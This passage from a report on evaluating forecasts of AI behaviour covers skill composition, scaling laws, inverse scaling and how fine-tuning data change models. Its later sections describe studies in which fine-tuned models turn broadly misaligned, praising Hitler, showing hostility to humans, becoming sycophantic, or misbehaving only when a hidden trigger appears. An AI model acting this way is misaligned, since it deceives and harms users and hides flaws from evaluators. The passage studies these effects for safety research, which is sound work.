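One way to reconcile these results is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it can only build on combinations that the model already sometimes gets right. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which a model is much more likely to solve occasionally than chains of four. If so, a forecaster should be able to predict whether training on chains of a given length will work from how often the model solves them over many attempts before training. An administrator could test this by choosing pairs and longer chains with similar initial success rates. If only the initial rate matters, both should improve.

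### Was the combination new to the model?

All these arguments depend on what was in the model's training data. If examples of repairing and translating programs together were common there, the assistant's success shows nothing about how it handles new combinations. People outside the developer usually can't search the training data, and even the developer may miss a combination that is worded differently.

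In *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), the evaluator picks k skills at random from a list of N and asks the model to write a text that uses all of them. A list of 100 skills has about 75 million subsets of five, so a random subset is unlikely to have appeared often in training. Yu and colleagues calculate that GPT-4's reasonable performance with k = 5 suggests it was combining skills in ways that were absent from its training data. The argument is strong for complete sets of five, but each set also contains ten pairs and ten triples, many of which may have appeared in training, so the model might need to add only one or two skills to a familiar combination.

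Other researchers use the model's behaviour to judge whether a task is unfamiliar. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) argues that its combined tasks were rare in training, on the evidence that the models assigned low probability to the text and did badly when given a few examples. Low accuracy is a risky criterion in a prediction evaluation, because choosing combinations that the model fails at leaves little variation in the results. Low text probability is safer evidence, though odd wording can make a familiar combination look new.

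With invented skills, researchers can keep a complete record of the combinations a model has trained on. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the string functions and counts a combination as new only if it was absent from both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning data. Invented skills are less realistic, however, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge about their own tasks. An administrator with enough access could teach a copy of the real model some invented functions, then test it on combinations of those and on combinations of ordinary skills. The teaching would change the model slightly, but if the copy combines the ordinary skills well and the invented ones badly, practice probably contributed a lot to its success with the ordinary ones.

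In Chan's procedure the developer makes the forecasts, and it may know that a combination was in the training data. If it correctly forecast success for that reason, it would be making a nearest-neighbour forecast from data that nobody else can see. The administrator could ask the developer to declare such combinations beforehand, and could then score them separately.

### Whose skills are they?

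The administrator's list of skills is itself a hypothesis about how the model does the task. The assistant may have learned to rewrite faulty Python as working JavaScript in one step, without repairing the Python first. A forecaster who multiplies 90% by 80% would then combine two numbers that have little to do with the model's method.

Some skills are also easier to combine than others. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), a follow-up to Skill-Mix, suggests that two rhetorical skills may be easier to combine than a rhetorical one and a logical one. In OMEGA, scores on combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points for the two best pairs of skills, but replacing either skill with a similar one cut the gains substantially. A list that treats all pairs alike would not capture these differences. An administrator could ask for two or three rival lists in advance and see which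 one best predicts the combinations that fail.

The administrator can also take the skills from the model's own work. In *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora write each of a model's Countdown solutions as a tree and treat every branch as a possible skill. They also warn that people often confuse learning to combine skills with learning to handle longer problems. The administrator can distinguish the two by including tasks that repeat one skill. Suppose the assistant repairs two separate faults in one program about 81% of the time, the rate expected if the repairs are independent, but succeeds at repairing and translating only 45% of the time. Then having to do two things doesn't explain the shortfall. If it succeeds only 45% of the time on both kinds of task, the forecaster should look for a limit on the number of steps rather than a problem with switching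 between skills.

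## Does holding out larger models test more than curve fitting?

Holding out larger models usually doesn't test more than curve fitting. Many results change smoothly as models get larger, so a forecaster can extend the curve without knowing what causes the trend. The test is harder when the trend bends beyond the initial results, because the forecaster then needs a reason to expect the bend.

In this design, the initial results come from smaller or weaker models, and the test evaluations put the same questions to a larger or stronger one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a careful example, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The researchers removed every run of one size, refitted all their formulas to the remaining runs, and predicted the missing ones. Removing the 50- or 200-million-parameter models tests only interpolation, whereas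 removing the largest models tests extrapolation. The researchers expect errors at least as large as in the extrapolation test when they predict results for models above 680 million parameters.

### Extending a scaling law

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula relating the loss to the resources that went into training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

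L(C) = aC^b + c.

C is the training compute, meaning the total amount of calculation used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes.

Suppose a = 1, b = −0.1 and c = 1.5, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the part of the loss above 1.5 by 10^−0.1, or 0.794.

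| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.82 |

A forecaster who has seen the losses of the first three models can solve for the three constants and predict 1.82 for a model with a thousand times more compute than any of those three. The calculation involves no claim about what the model has learned, but it does depend on the formula. Someone who assumed no irreducible loss and fitted a power law to the second and third points would predict 1.71.

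Scaling laws also assume that developers train the large model as skilfully as the small ones. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* points out that laws based on model size and data assume optimal values for all the other training settings, which can take a lot of effort to find.

### Why task success is harder to forecast

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and training reduces it directly, so small improvements show up reliably. A task score usually records only whether the whole answer was right. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

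| Success at each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at all ten steps | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

The first two models would usually solve at most one of 100 such tasks. Raising accuracy at each step from 80% to 95% then increases the score from 11% to 60%.

Suppose the initial results come from the models with 60%, 70% and 80% success at each step, and the administrator holds out the one with 90%. A straight line fitted to the three task scores gives a forecast of 15%, far below the true 35%. A forecaster who suspects that the task has ten steps can take the tenth root of each score, see that success at each step rises by ten percentage points from one model to the next, and forecast 35%.

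A curve fitter could come close to that result without a mechanism hypothesis, because the last score is 3.8 times the one before it, and multiplying by 3.8 again gives 41%. The administrator could tell the two forecasters apart by changing the number of steps. The step hypothesis predicts 59% on five-step tasks and 12% on twenty-step tasks, whereas a curve fitter who has seen only ten-step scores has no basis for either forecast.

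*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a general version of this calculation. If the loss on token i of the correct answer is cᵢN^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, the model produces that token with probability exp(−cᵢN^(−α)). Multiplying over all the tokens gives

P(success) = exp(−cN^(−α)),

where c is the sum of the cᵢ. The logarithm of success therefore follows a power law even when success itself shoots up. The derivation assumes that every token improves at the same rate and has no irreducible loss.

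Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identify a further problem with multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Whether a model answers correctly depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, a small model that gives the right option 20% and three wrong options 10% each answers correctly. If a larger model gives the right option 40% but one wrong option 45%, it answers incorrectly, although the probability of the right option has doubled. Someone forecasting the score therefore has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options change.

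### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and other researchers described "emergent abilities", where models perform near chance on a task until they reach a certain size and then improve. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jump can come from the choice of metric. In the ten-step example, success at each step rises steadily while success at the whole task seems to appear suddenly.

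*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that changing the metric removes the jump in performance in some cases but not in others. Randomness in training can also produce an apparent jump, as in the multiple-choice experiment with 80 seeds.

An administrator can leave the dispute unsettled and, before treating a jump as a hard case, look for a finer measure that rises smoothly in the smaller models, such as the probability of the correct answer. If there is one, a forecaster can probably predict the jump by curve fitting. The jump still matters to a regulator, who cares whether a model can complete a dangerous task, however smoothly its success at each step has improved.

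### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The best-known advance forecasts of this kind are in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI fitted the formula above to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results.

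The team also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For a group of problems, the formula was

−E[ln(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E is the average over the problems. This has the same form as the power law for the logarithm of success. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, because it couldn't estimate very low pass rates well, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. Predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

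This was a real forecast and a considerable engineering achievement, since the developers built a training process that behaved consistently across a huge range of compute. But they made the forecast by fitting a curve, so its success is not evidence that they understood how GPT-4 writes programs.

An outsider predicted GPT-4's score on one benchmark fairly well using public information. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, a post on LessWrong, reports a forecast that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the forecast was 7 points too low. Using GPT-3.5's score of 70.0% as the forecast would have given an error of 16 points. The post explains that the forecast assumed that benchmark scores improve in proportion to reductions in loss and that GPT-4 contained no significant algorithmic advances.

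### Trends that reverse

Larger models do worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find such tasks, which attracted 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. The organisers checked the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that an entry couldn't win just because of a quirk in one public model series. They proposed four causes for the decline in performance.

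| Proposed cause | Example of a winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | Repeat a sentence that contains a typo without correcting it |
| The model imitates flaws in its training text | From "if P then Q" and "not Q", infer "not P" |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer ordinary questions after someone has inserted "not" |
| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | Hindsight Neglect |

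In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, but in every example in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the final question breaks this pattern, for instance with a bad bet that happened to win. A model that has learned to judge bets by whether the person won gets every example right but the final question wrong.

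Some of these downward trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell with scale and then rose again. It kept falling on four, and for the PaLM models it rose throughout on one. The trend on Hindsight Neglect also reversed with GPT-4. The opposite happened on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, where performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

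A forecaster who extended all 11 downward trends to PaLM would have been right on four of them, and one who predicted that none would continue would have been right on the other seven. A forecaster could therefore have shown insight only by predicting which trends would continue.

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor. Suppose a question has two options. A model can do the real task with probability t and, independently, the distractor with probability d. It answers correctly if it can do the real task, incorrectly if it can do only the distractor, and guesses if it can do neither. Its accuracy is t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2. The numbers below are invented.

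| Model | Can do the distractor (d) | Can do the real task (t) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 19% |
| Large | 90% | 80% | 81% |

A curve through the first two accuracies slopes downwards. The distractor hypothesis allows for an eventual rise, but a forecaster can't use it to predict when the rise will come without also predicting t. Wei and colleagues call the hypothesis speculative and didn't test it directly. They also note that measuring the distractor alone would be an imperfect check, because the two tasks may interact.

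The hypothesis does predict that a worked example should help if its correct answer differs from the distractor's. With one example in the prompt, all four tasks that had continued to get worse became flat or U-shaped. This partly supports the hypothesis, although examples help with many tasks for other reasons. The reversals were also often incomplete, with the largest model no better than the smallest.

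### How often task trends fail

Reversals and other irregular trends are common. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling project and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and task performance on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to predict.

A smooth trend in one study may also be absent from another. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance rose and fell in one project but followed a clean scaling law in another. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues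 acknowledge that their data came from only two projects, which may share biases, and that better methods may make task trends easier to predict.

A good fit to the initial results doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits curves to the first 80,000 steps of a training run and predicts accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, each curve explained more than 90% of the variation in the initial results. The table gives the typical errors (root mean square) at 1.4 million steps, in percentage points.

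| Task | Curve based on loss | Curve based on compute | Curve based on a task-specific measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.4 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| BoolQ | 11.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| SocialIQA | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Winogrande | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The third method uses expert solutions to the task, which probably explains its success on HellaSwag. The longer run changes the amount of training rather than model size, but the same lesson applies. An administrator who wants a fair trend baseline should try several curves and compare their forecasts on a held-out model before the real test.

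### A predictor with no theory

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast task scores from the records of other training runs. It sees a model's scores during the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual words in a sample of text, then predicts the remaining scores. The researchers trained it on models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and tested it on four kinds of held-out run:

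- New random seeds, with familiar model sizes and training data.
- New pretraining data, using models trained on a dataset called C4.
- A new model family, Pythia, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.
- New tasks, with 13 of the 66 tasks missing from the predictor's training.

In the January 2026 version, the neural predictor's average error was 2.04 percentage points, compared with 3.29 for logistic curves fitted separately to each task, even though the curves had the advantage of receiving the model's true future loss. The curves did worse as the shifts got harder. In a later version, where the averages are 1.99 and 3.56 points, their error was about four times as large on new families as on new seeds. The neural predictor's error was similar on new and familiar tasks. It was slightly higher on new tasks in the January version and slightly lower in the later one.

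The errors also varied by task. The middle column below is for a version of the predictor that sees only the earlier scores.

| Task | Logistic curve | Earlier scores only | Full neural predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.17 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.74 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| MMLU | 3.32 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| BoolQ | 5.67 | 6.01 | 5.39 |
| WinoGrande | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

On the first three tasks, most of the improvement came from recognising how scores tend to develop during training. On the last two, the predictor was hardly better than the curve. It used no hypothesis about how models solve any of these tasks, so a human forecaster could match it without having one. However, this was easier than forecasting a model before training, because the predictor was given the start of each run.

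### When scale calls for a mechanism hypothesis

Predicting an irregular trend therefore does not always test whether the forecaster understands the mechanism. If other models or tasks have already shown a similar bend, a flexible program can learn its shape from them, as probably happened with the arithmetic jump in the BIG-bench records. When no earlier result shows the bend, the forecaster needs a hypothesis specific enough to predict which tasks will bend and roughly where.

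Pairs of tasks can test whether a hypothesis predicts more than curve fitting does. The two tasks in a pair should show the same trend in the smaller models, but the hypothesis should predict different results for them in the larger model. A baseline that extrapolates the trend then makes the same forecast for both tasks. If there are eight pairs and the trend reverses for exactly one task in each, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 256 chance of picking the right task every time. The pairs should involve different distractors, so that they count as separate tests.

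The administrator could also change the feature that supposedly causes the trend. In Hindsight Neglect, the examples could include some good bets that lost and bad bets that won. If the distractor hypothesis is right, medium-sized models should then do much better. A forecaster who knows only the original scores has no reason to expect this improvement.

### Other changes between frontier models

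Models in research families such as Pythia differ mainly in size, but successive frontier models also differ in data, post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant) and how much computation they use to answer a question.

GPT-4's score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K shows how hard it is to separate the effect of scale from other changes between models. GPT-4 scored 92.0%, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. But OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data, and it prompted GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5, to reason step by step. The two scores therefore don't show how much of the 35-point difference came from scale. The GPT-4 Technical Report also omits the model's size, training compute and data, so outsiders can't say exactly how large the shift was.

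Differences in data are a particular problem for scaling laws. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in size, architecture and training settings as long as the pretraining data stay the same. If the data differ, two models with the same loss may have different abilities. McKenzie and colleagues warn that comparing model families by training compute can also mislead, because families split compute differently between model size and data.

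The computation a model uses to answer can matter as much as its training. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra did far better at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort. A forecast for the next model therefore means little unless the administrator specifies the effort setting, the prompt and the harness. Even with these fixed, a correct forecast would show that the forecaster can predict the developer's next release, not that they understand the effect of model size.

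Chan's control group is also unusually strong when larger models are held out, because the basic facts its members receive include the inputs to a scaling law, such as training compute and model size. If they also see the initial results, they can fit the same curves as the developer. The developer may still forecast better because it has private knowledge of the new training data, so the administrator should give the control group a description of that data too.

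### Too few new models

A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, so a forecaster's record builds up slowly. Testing each model on many benchmarks helps less than it seems, because a model that is better than expected on one benchmark is often better than expected on others. If the errors on n benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information on the forecaster's average error as

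n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 40 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

The administrator can learn more from each model by scoring the forecast of its overall improvement separately from the forecast of how its gains differ between benchmarks. Suppose a developer forecasts gains of 5, 10 and 15 points on three benchmarks, and the actual gains are 10, 15 and 20. The developer underestimated the overall improvement but correctly predicted the differences between benchmarks. With separate scores, an error about the model's general ability doesn't hide how accurate the rest of the forecast was.

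Older models could provide more cases, but forecasters may already know their results. An administrator could instead train a new family of small models and keep the largest one's results secret. That gives a clean test of scale at a manageable cost, but even the largest model may be too small to show the behaviour of interest.

OpenAI proposed in 2023 to register forecasts of various capabilities before large training runs begin, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If several developers did this with the same benchmarks and published baselines, each new model would add to a shared record instead of being an isolated test.

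## How well can the effects of new fine-tuning data be forecast?

Forecasts of how new fine-tuning data will change a model are still poor if the forecaster has to make them before the training run. They are much better if the forecaster can measure part of the result first, or use the same data's effect on another model as the forecast.

In this design, the initial results show how several datasets changed a model, and the forecaster predicts the effect of a dataset the model hasn't trained on. For the coding assistant, the administrator might report how often it refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on recipes, legal letters and chess commentary. The forecaster then predicts its refusal rate after fine-tuning on customer-service conversations.

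A forecaster who relies on similarity has to compare datasets, and it is hard to know which similarities matter. Two datasets can share a topic, a tone, a typical answer length, or the sort of character who might have written them. Each test case also requires a training run, so there are usually far fewer cases than in a test built from prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprise from new fine-tuning data dates from early 2025. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and other researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, discovered it by chance. Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, a blog post about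 the study, reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave troubling answers to non-coding questions about 20% of the time.

A control experiment hints at the cause. In one version of the data, the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code is still insecure, but models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. A forecaster who compared only the code would have expected both datasets to have the same effect, while one who thought that models learn from the intent behind the code would have expected a difference.

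The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The Decoder reports that these models were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present but behaved normally otherwise. An administrator who didn't know the trigger would therefore have recorded no effect.

In a follow-up on what they called "weird generalization", Betley, Evans and others fine-tuned models on data that looked harmless. They trained one model to give birds their outdated nineteenth-century names, and it began to behave in other conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Another dataset contained personal details that match Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, none of which identifies him on its own. Models trained on it adopted his persona. Someone forecasting from the topic of the data would have expected the first model to change how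 it talks about birds and the second to change how it talks about music, and little else.

### Did experts fail to predict it?

Before publishing the first emergent misalignment result, the researchers surveyed others in the field, according to their description quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). Respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

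Mixing real and invented results was a good precaution, because people who know that something happened tend to find it obvious. But the respondents rated how surprising the results were and gave no probabilities, so the survey was not a prediction evaluation. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from it or compare the respondents with a baseline.

A single surprising result is also weak evidence of how well experts forecast. If well-calibrated experts give each of ten results a 10% chance, one of the ten should happen on average. Showing that experts forecast badly would take many experiments, chosen before anyone knew the results, because researchers are more likely to publicise surprising results. The same list would have provided such a test if respondents had estimated the share of misaligned answers after each kind of training.

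### Forecasting after the first surprise

Once one case of emergent misalignment is known, similar cases are much easier to predict. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a study at Imperial College London in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also caused emergent misalignment, at higher rates than insecure code did. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates for three such models, each based on 1,344 answers to questions outside the model's training topic. The medical model was misaligned in 26.8% of answers, the financial model in 34.5% and the sports model in 27.3%. Using the medical rate to forecast the other two would have given errors of 7.7 percentage points for finance and 0.5 for sports.

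It is harder to predict which harmless-looking datasets will cause misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on two sets of odd but benign preferences, one aesthetic and the other scatological. The models' coherent replies were misaligned 5.88% and 4.52% of the time. Other researchers had found a rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. A forecaster who expected only malicious data to cause misalignment would have been wrong, though rates this low depend heavily on how the replies are graded.

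In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) graded 547,156 answers to medical and DIY questions twice, first with their own instructions and then with those of Betley's team. They found 25.4% of the answers unsafe with their own instructions, but only 4.3% with the Betley team's. A forecast of 20% would therefore have been nearly right or far too high depending on the instructions used, so the administrator has to give them to the forecaster.

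*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed. If forecasters have to predict each behaviour, it is harder for them to succeed by copying a typical overall rate.

Fine-tuning data sometimes changes a model's behaviour because of a trivial feature of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, mainly because of a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A forecaster who attributed the quick cure to the good behaviour in the examples would have predicted it correctly but been wrong about what happened once the lengths were evened out.

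In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the findings, Evans suggests that bad behaviour spreads because training rewards malice in one domain while nothing maintains good behaviour elsewhere. If so, adding well-behaved conversations on other subjects should limit the spread even if the code stays insecure. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) turns such ideas into a checklist of four suspected drivers, each rated from 0 to 100. They include whether the data teach a coherent bad character, whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional, and whether it reflects a broad attitude. A forecaster can fill in such a checklist before any training, so it can be tested properly.

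### How training on one value changes others

Training models on values that developers want can also have side effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They measured such effects on a large scale.

The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work and answering without preaching. For each of 49 of these values, they trained a copy of each of four open models on that value alone. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They did this with each of two training methods, one using pairs of better and worse responses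 and the other using example conversations.

The transfer score is the change in a model's score after training, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a model scores 0.60 on honesty, and training on a different value raises this to 0.70. Honesty could have risen by at most 0.40, so transfer is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If honesty had fallen to 0.45, out of a possible fall of 0.60, transfer would have been −0.15/0.60 = −0.25.

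The researchers then tried to predict which pairs of values would have high transfer, using several measures of similarity. One measure compared embeddings of the values' written descriptions. Others used the model's activations, for example through persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations on responses that support a value and on responses that oppose it. Across all pairs, the rank correlation with actual transfer was 0.05 for descriptions and 0.45 for the best activation methods.

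Similarity between the descriptions of the values was almost useless for ranking the effects, even though a person reading a constitution would naturally compare those descriptions. Part of the problem was the choice of text to embed. The same embedding program did considerably better, still without access to the model's internals, when the researchers gave it examples of responses that follow or violate each value.

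The researchers' ceiling of 0.89 is the correlation between the actual results and a version of them made symmetric. It mainly shows what is lost by using a symmetric measure such as similarity, since training on value A may change value B more than training on B changes A. It isn't a noise ceiling, because both versions of the results contain the same random variation. A forecaster who can't foresee that variation would have a ceiling below 0.89.

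Even the activation methods are only better ways to measure similarity, and they don't provide a hypothesis about mechanism. If two persona vectors point in similar directions, the two values tend to change together, but the similarity doesn't explain why. The forecast is also the same whichever of the two values is trained. A mechanism hypothesis would have to be more specific, for instance that training a model to be direct also makes it less cautious because the training examples reward short answers without warnings. If that is true, the effect will disappear when the examples are direct but keep their warnings.

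Persona vectors do seem useful beyond the original task. The researchers trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values and inserted a response that violated those values into its conversations. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors returned to their values more consistently, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

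If another model has already been trained on the same value, though, copying its results works far better than comparing activations. Transfer results for different models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same, and 0.58 to 0.69 when it differed, which is still well above 0.45. An administrator who wants to test more than copying should therefore hold out whole values, not just models. A baseline that forecasts the average change in each tested value would also help, since some values may rise or fall after almost any training.

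### Asking the model to predict its own training

A model might also forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning. The simplest method is to put some of the training examples in the prompt, ask an unrelated question, and treat the answer as the forecast. However, this method is poor at predicting the effects of fine-tuning outside the examples' own subject. Betley et al. found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning but not when the examples were only in the prompt.

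Researchers have tried to close this gap by training a model to forecast. They chose 100 subjects on which people seek advice, such as careers and finance, and fine-tuned models on slightly evil advice about each. They then trained another copy of the model, the forecaster, to read examples from one subject and give the answers that a model fine-tuned on them would give about another subject.

The forecaster trained on 2,500 pairs made from 50 of the subjects, and every test pair included at least one new subject. A language model graded how evil the predicted and actual answers were, and the error was the difference between the two grades. One baseline pooled the actual answers by test subject, and another pooled them by the subject the model had been fine-tuned on.

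The trained forecaster beat both of these baselines and the untrained model when it had 4 billion parameters, but its errors were larger than both baselines' when it had 0.5 billion. At the smaller size, the choice of fine-tuning subject hardly affected the results, so the baseline that ignored the subject was almost perfect. The smaller model's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether small models can forecast their own training.

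Evil advice is also fairly predictable for people who know about emergent misalignment, so the researchers tried trivial beliefs and preferences. The method worked well with a 14-billion-parameter model, but many of these effects were also easy to guess. For example, a model trained to say it dreams of being an artist was more likely to say it handles stress through creative activities.

In one of their less obvious examples, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about places with the old German names of cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig. The original model had answered "Ukraine" when asked which country suffers most from aggression, but the fine-tuned model answered "Poland". The trained forecaster predicted that it would answer "Belgium". People who knew the history might have made a better prediction.

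The researchers also wanted to test the method on effects that people can't predict. They tried nine cases from the weird generalization study, as well as reversed facts, historical figures and broad personas. They couldn't reproduce the surprising effects in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and suspect that the models were too small. It is therefore unknown whether this kind of forecaster can predict anything that people can't. An administrator planning such a test should first do a trial run to check that the surprising effect occurs in a model of the size they plan to use.

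### One line for many models

Forecasting is much easier when the forecaster can measure how well the model learned the behaviour in its training domain. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to agree with users even when they are wrong (sycophancy). They compared how often each model showed the trained behaviour on the training topic and on other topics.

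The two rates lay close to a straight line after the probit transform that Miller and colleagues used for image recognition. The researchers fitted one line for each pair of topics, with all the models and training settings together. The line explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs in the main analysis. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training less reduced bad behaviour on other topics mainly by reducing it on the training topic too.

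The line also predicted results for models that were not used to fit it, though less accurately. For each pair of topics, the researchers fitted the line to four of the five models and used it to predict the results of the fifth.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² on the left-out model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

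A negative R² means the line did worse than a constant forecast equal to the left-out model's average. This can happen when the model's rates barely vary. When the researchers left out OLMo-3-7B and predicted its unsafe cooking advice after training on extreme sports, the typical error was 14 points and R² was −6.81.

For these behaviours, forecasters can use a calibrated line instead of a theory of why the behaviours spread. However, the line requires the rate on the training topic, which nobody can measure until training is finished. A developer could use the line instead of testing every other topic, but not to decide whether a dataset is safe to train on. An administrator who gives forecasters the rate on the training topic should use this line as the trend baseline.

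The line no longer forecasts accurately when the developer changes which layers the training can alter. Mukherjee and colleagues compared training only the first three layers of a model with training only the last three. For generalisation from medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 for the first layers and 0.37 for the last. Across models and pairs of topics, the slope was lower for the last layers in 48 of 50 comparisons.

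Suppose the line for training the whole model has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.5 (both invented). A model that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time should then give unsafe DIY advice 61% of the time. If the developer trains only the last layers and the slope falls to 0.35 with the same intercept, the true rate is 48%, so the old line's forecast is 13 percentage points too high.

Slopes alone can mislead because the intercepts may differ too, so the researchers also compared pairs of runs with nearly equal unsafe rates on the training topic. Across all pairs, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the unsafe rate on other topics by a median of only 2 points. Among pairs in which both runs were unsafe on the training topic at least half the time, the median difference was 28 points.

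For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Sycophantic models behaved about as badly on new topics as on the one they were trained on. A forecaster who had seen only the unsafe-advice results and expected the same pattern for sycophancy would have been wrong.

The researchers don't know why the layers matter. Perhaps some layers can more easily represent features that affect many topics. To look for such layers, they added an "unsafe" direction to the activations of an untrained model, one layer at a time. This had the strongest effect in the middle layers, while the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where the behaviour is easiest to elicit therefore don't explain where training makes it spread. A good test of any new explanation would be to predict the slope for another behaviour before anyone has measured it.

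### Forecasts from activations before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, attempt the harder task of predicting a dataset's effects before any training. They focus on data that seem unrelated to those effects. In earlier work on "subliminal learning", models picked up preferences, such as a favourite animal, from innocuous data like sequences of numbers. A forecaster can learn very little about the effects of such data by reading them.

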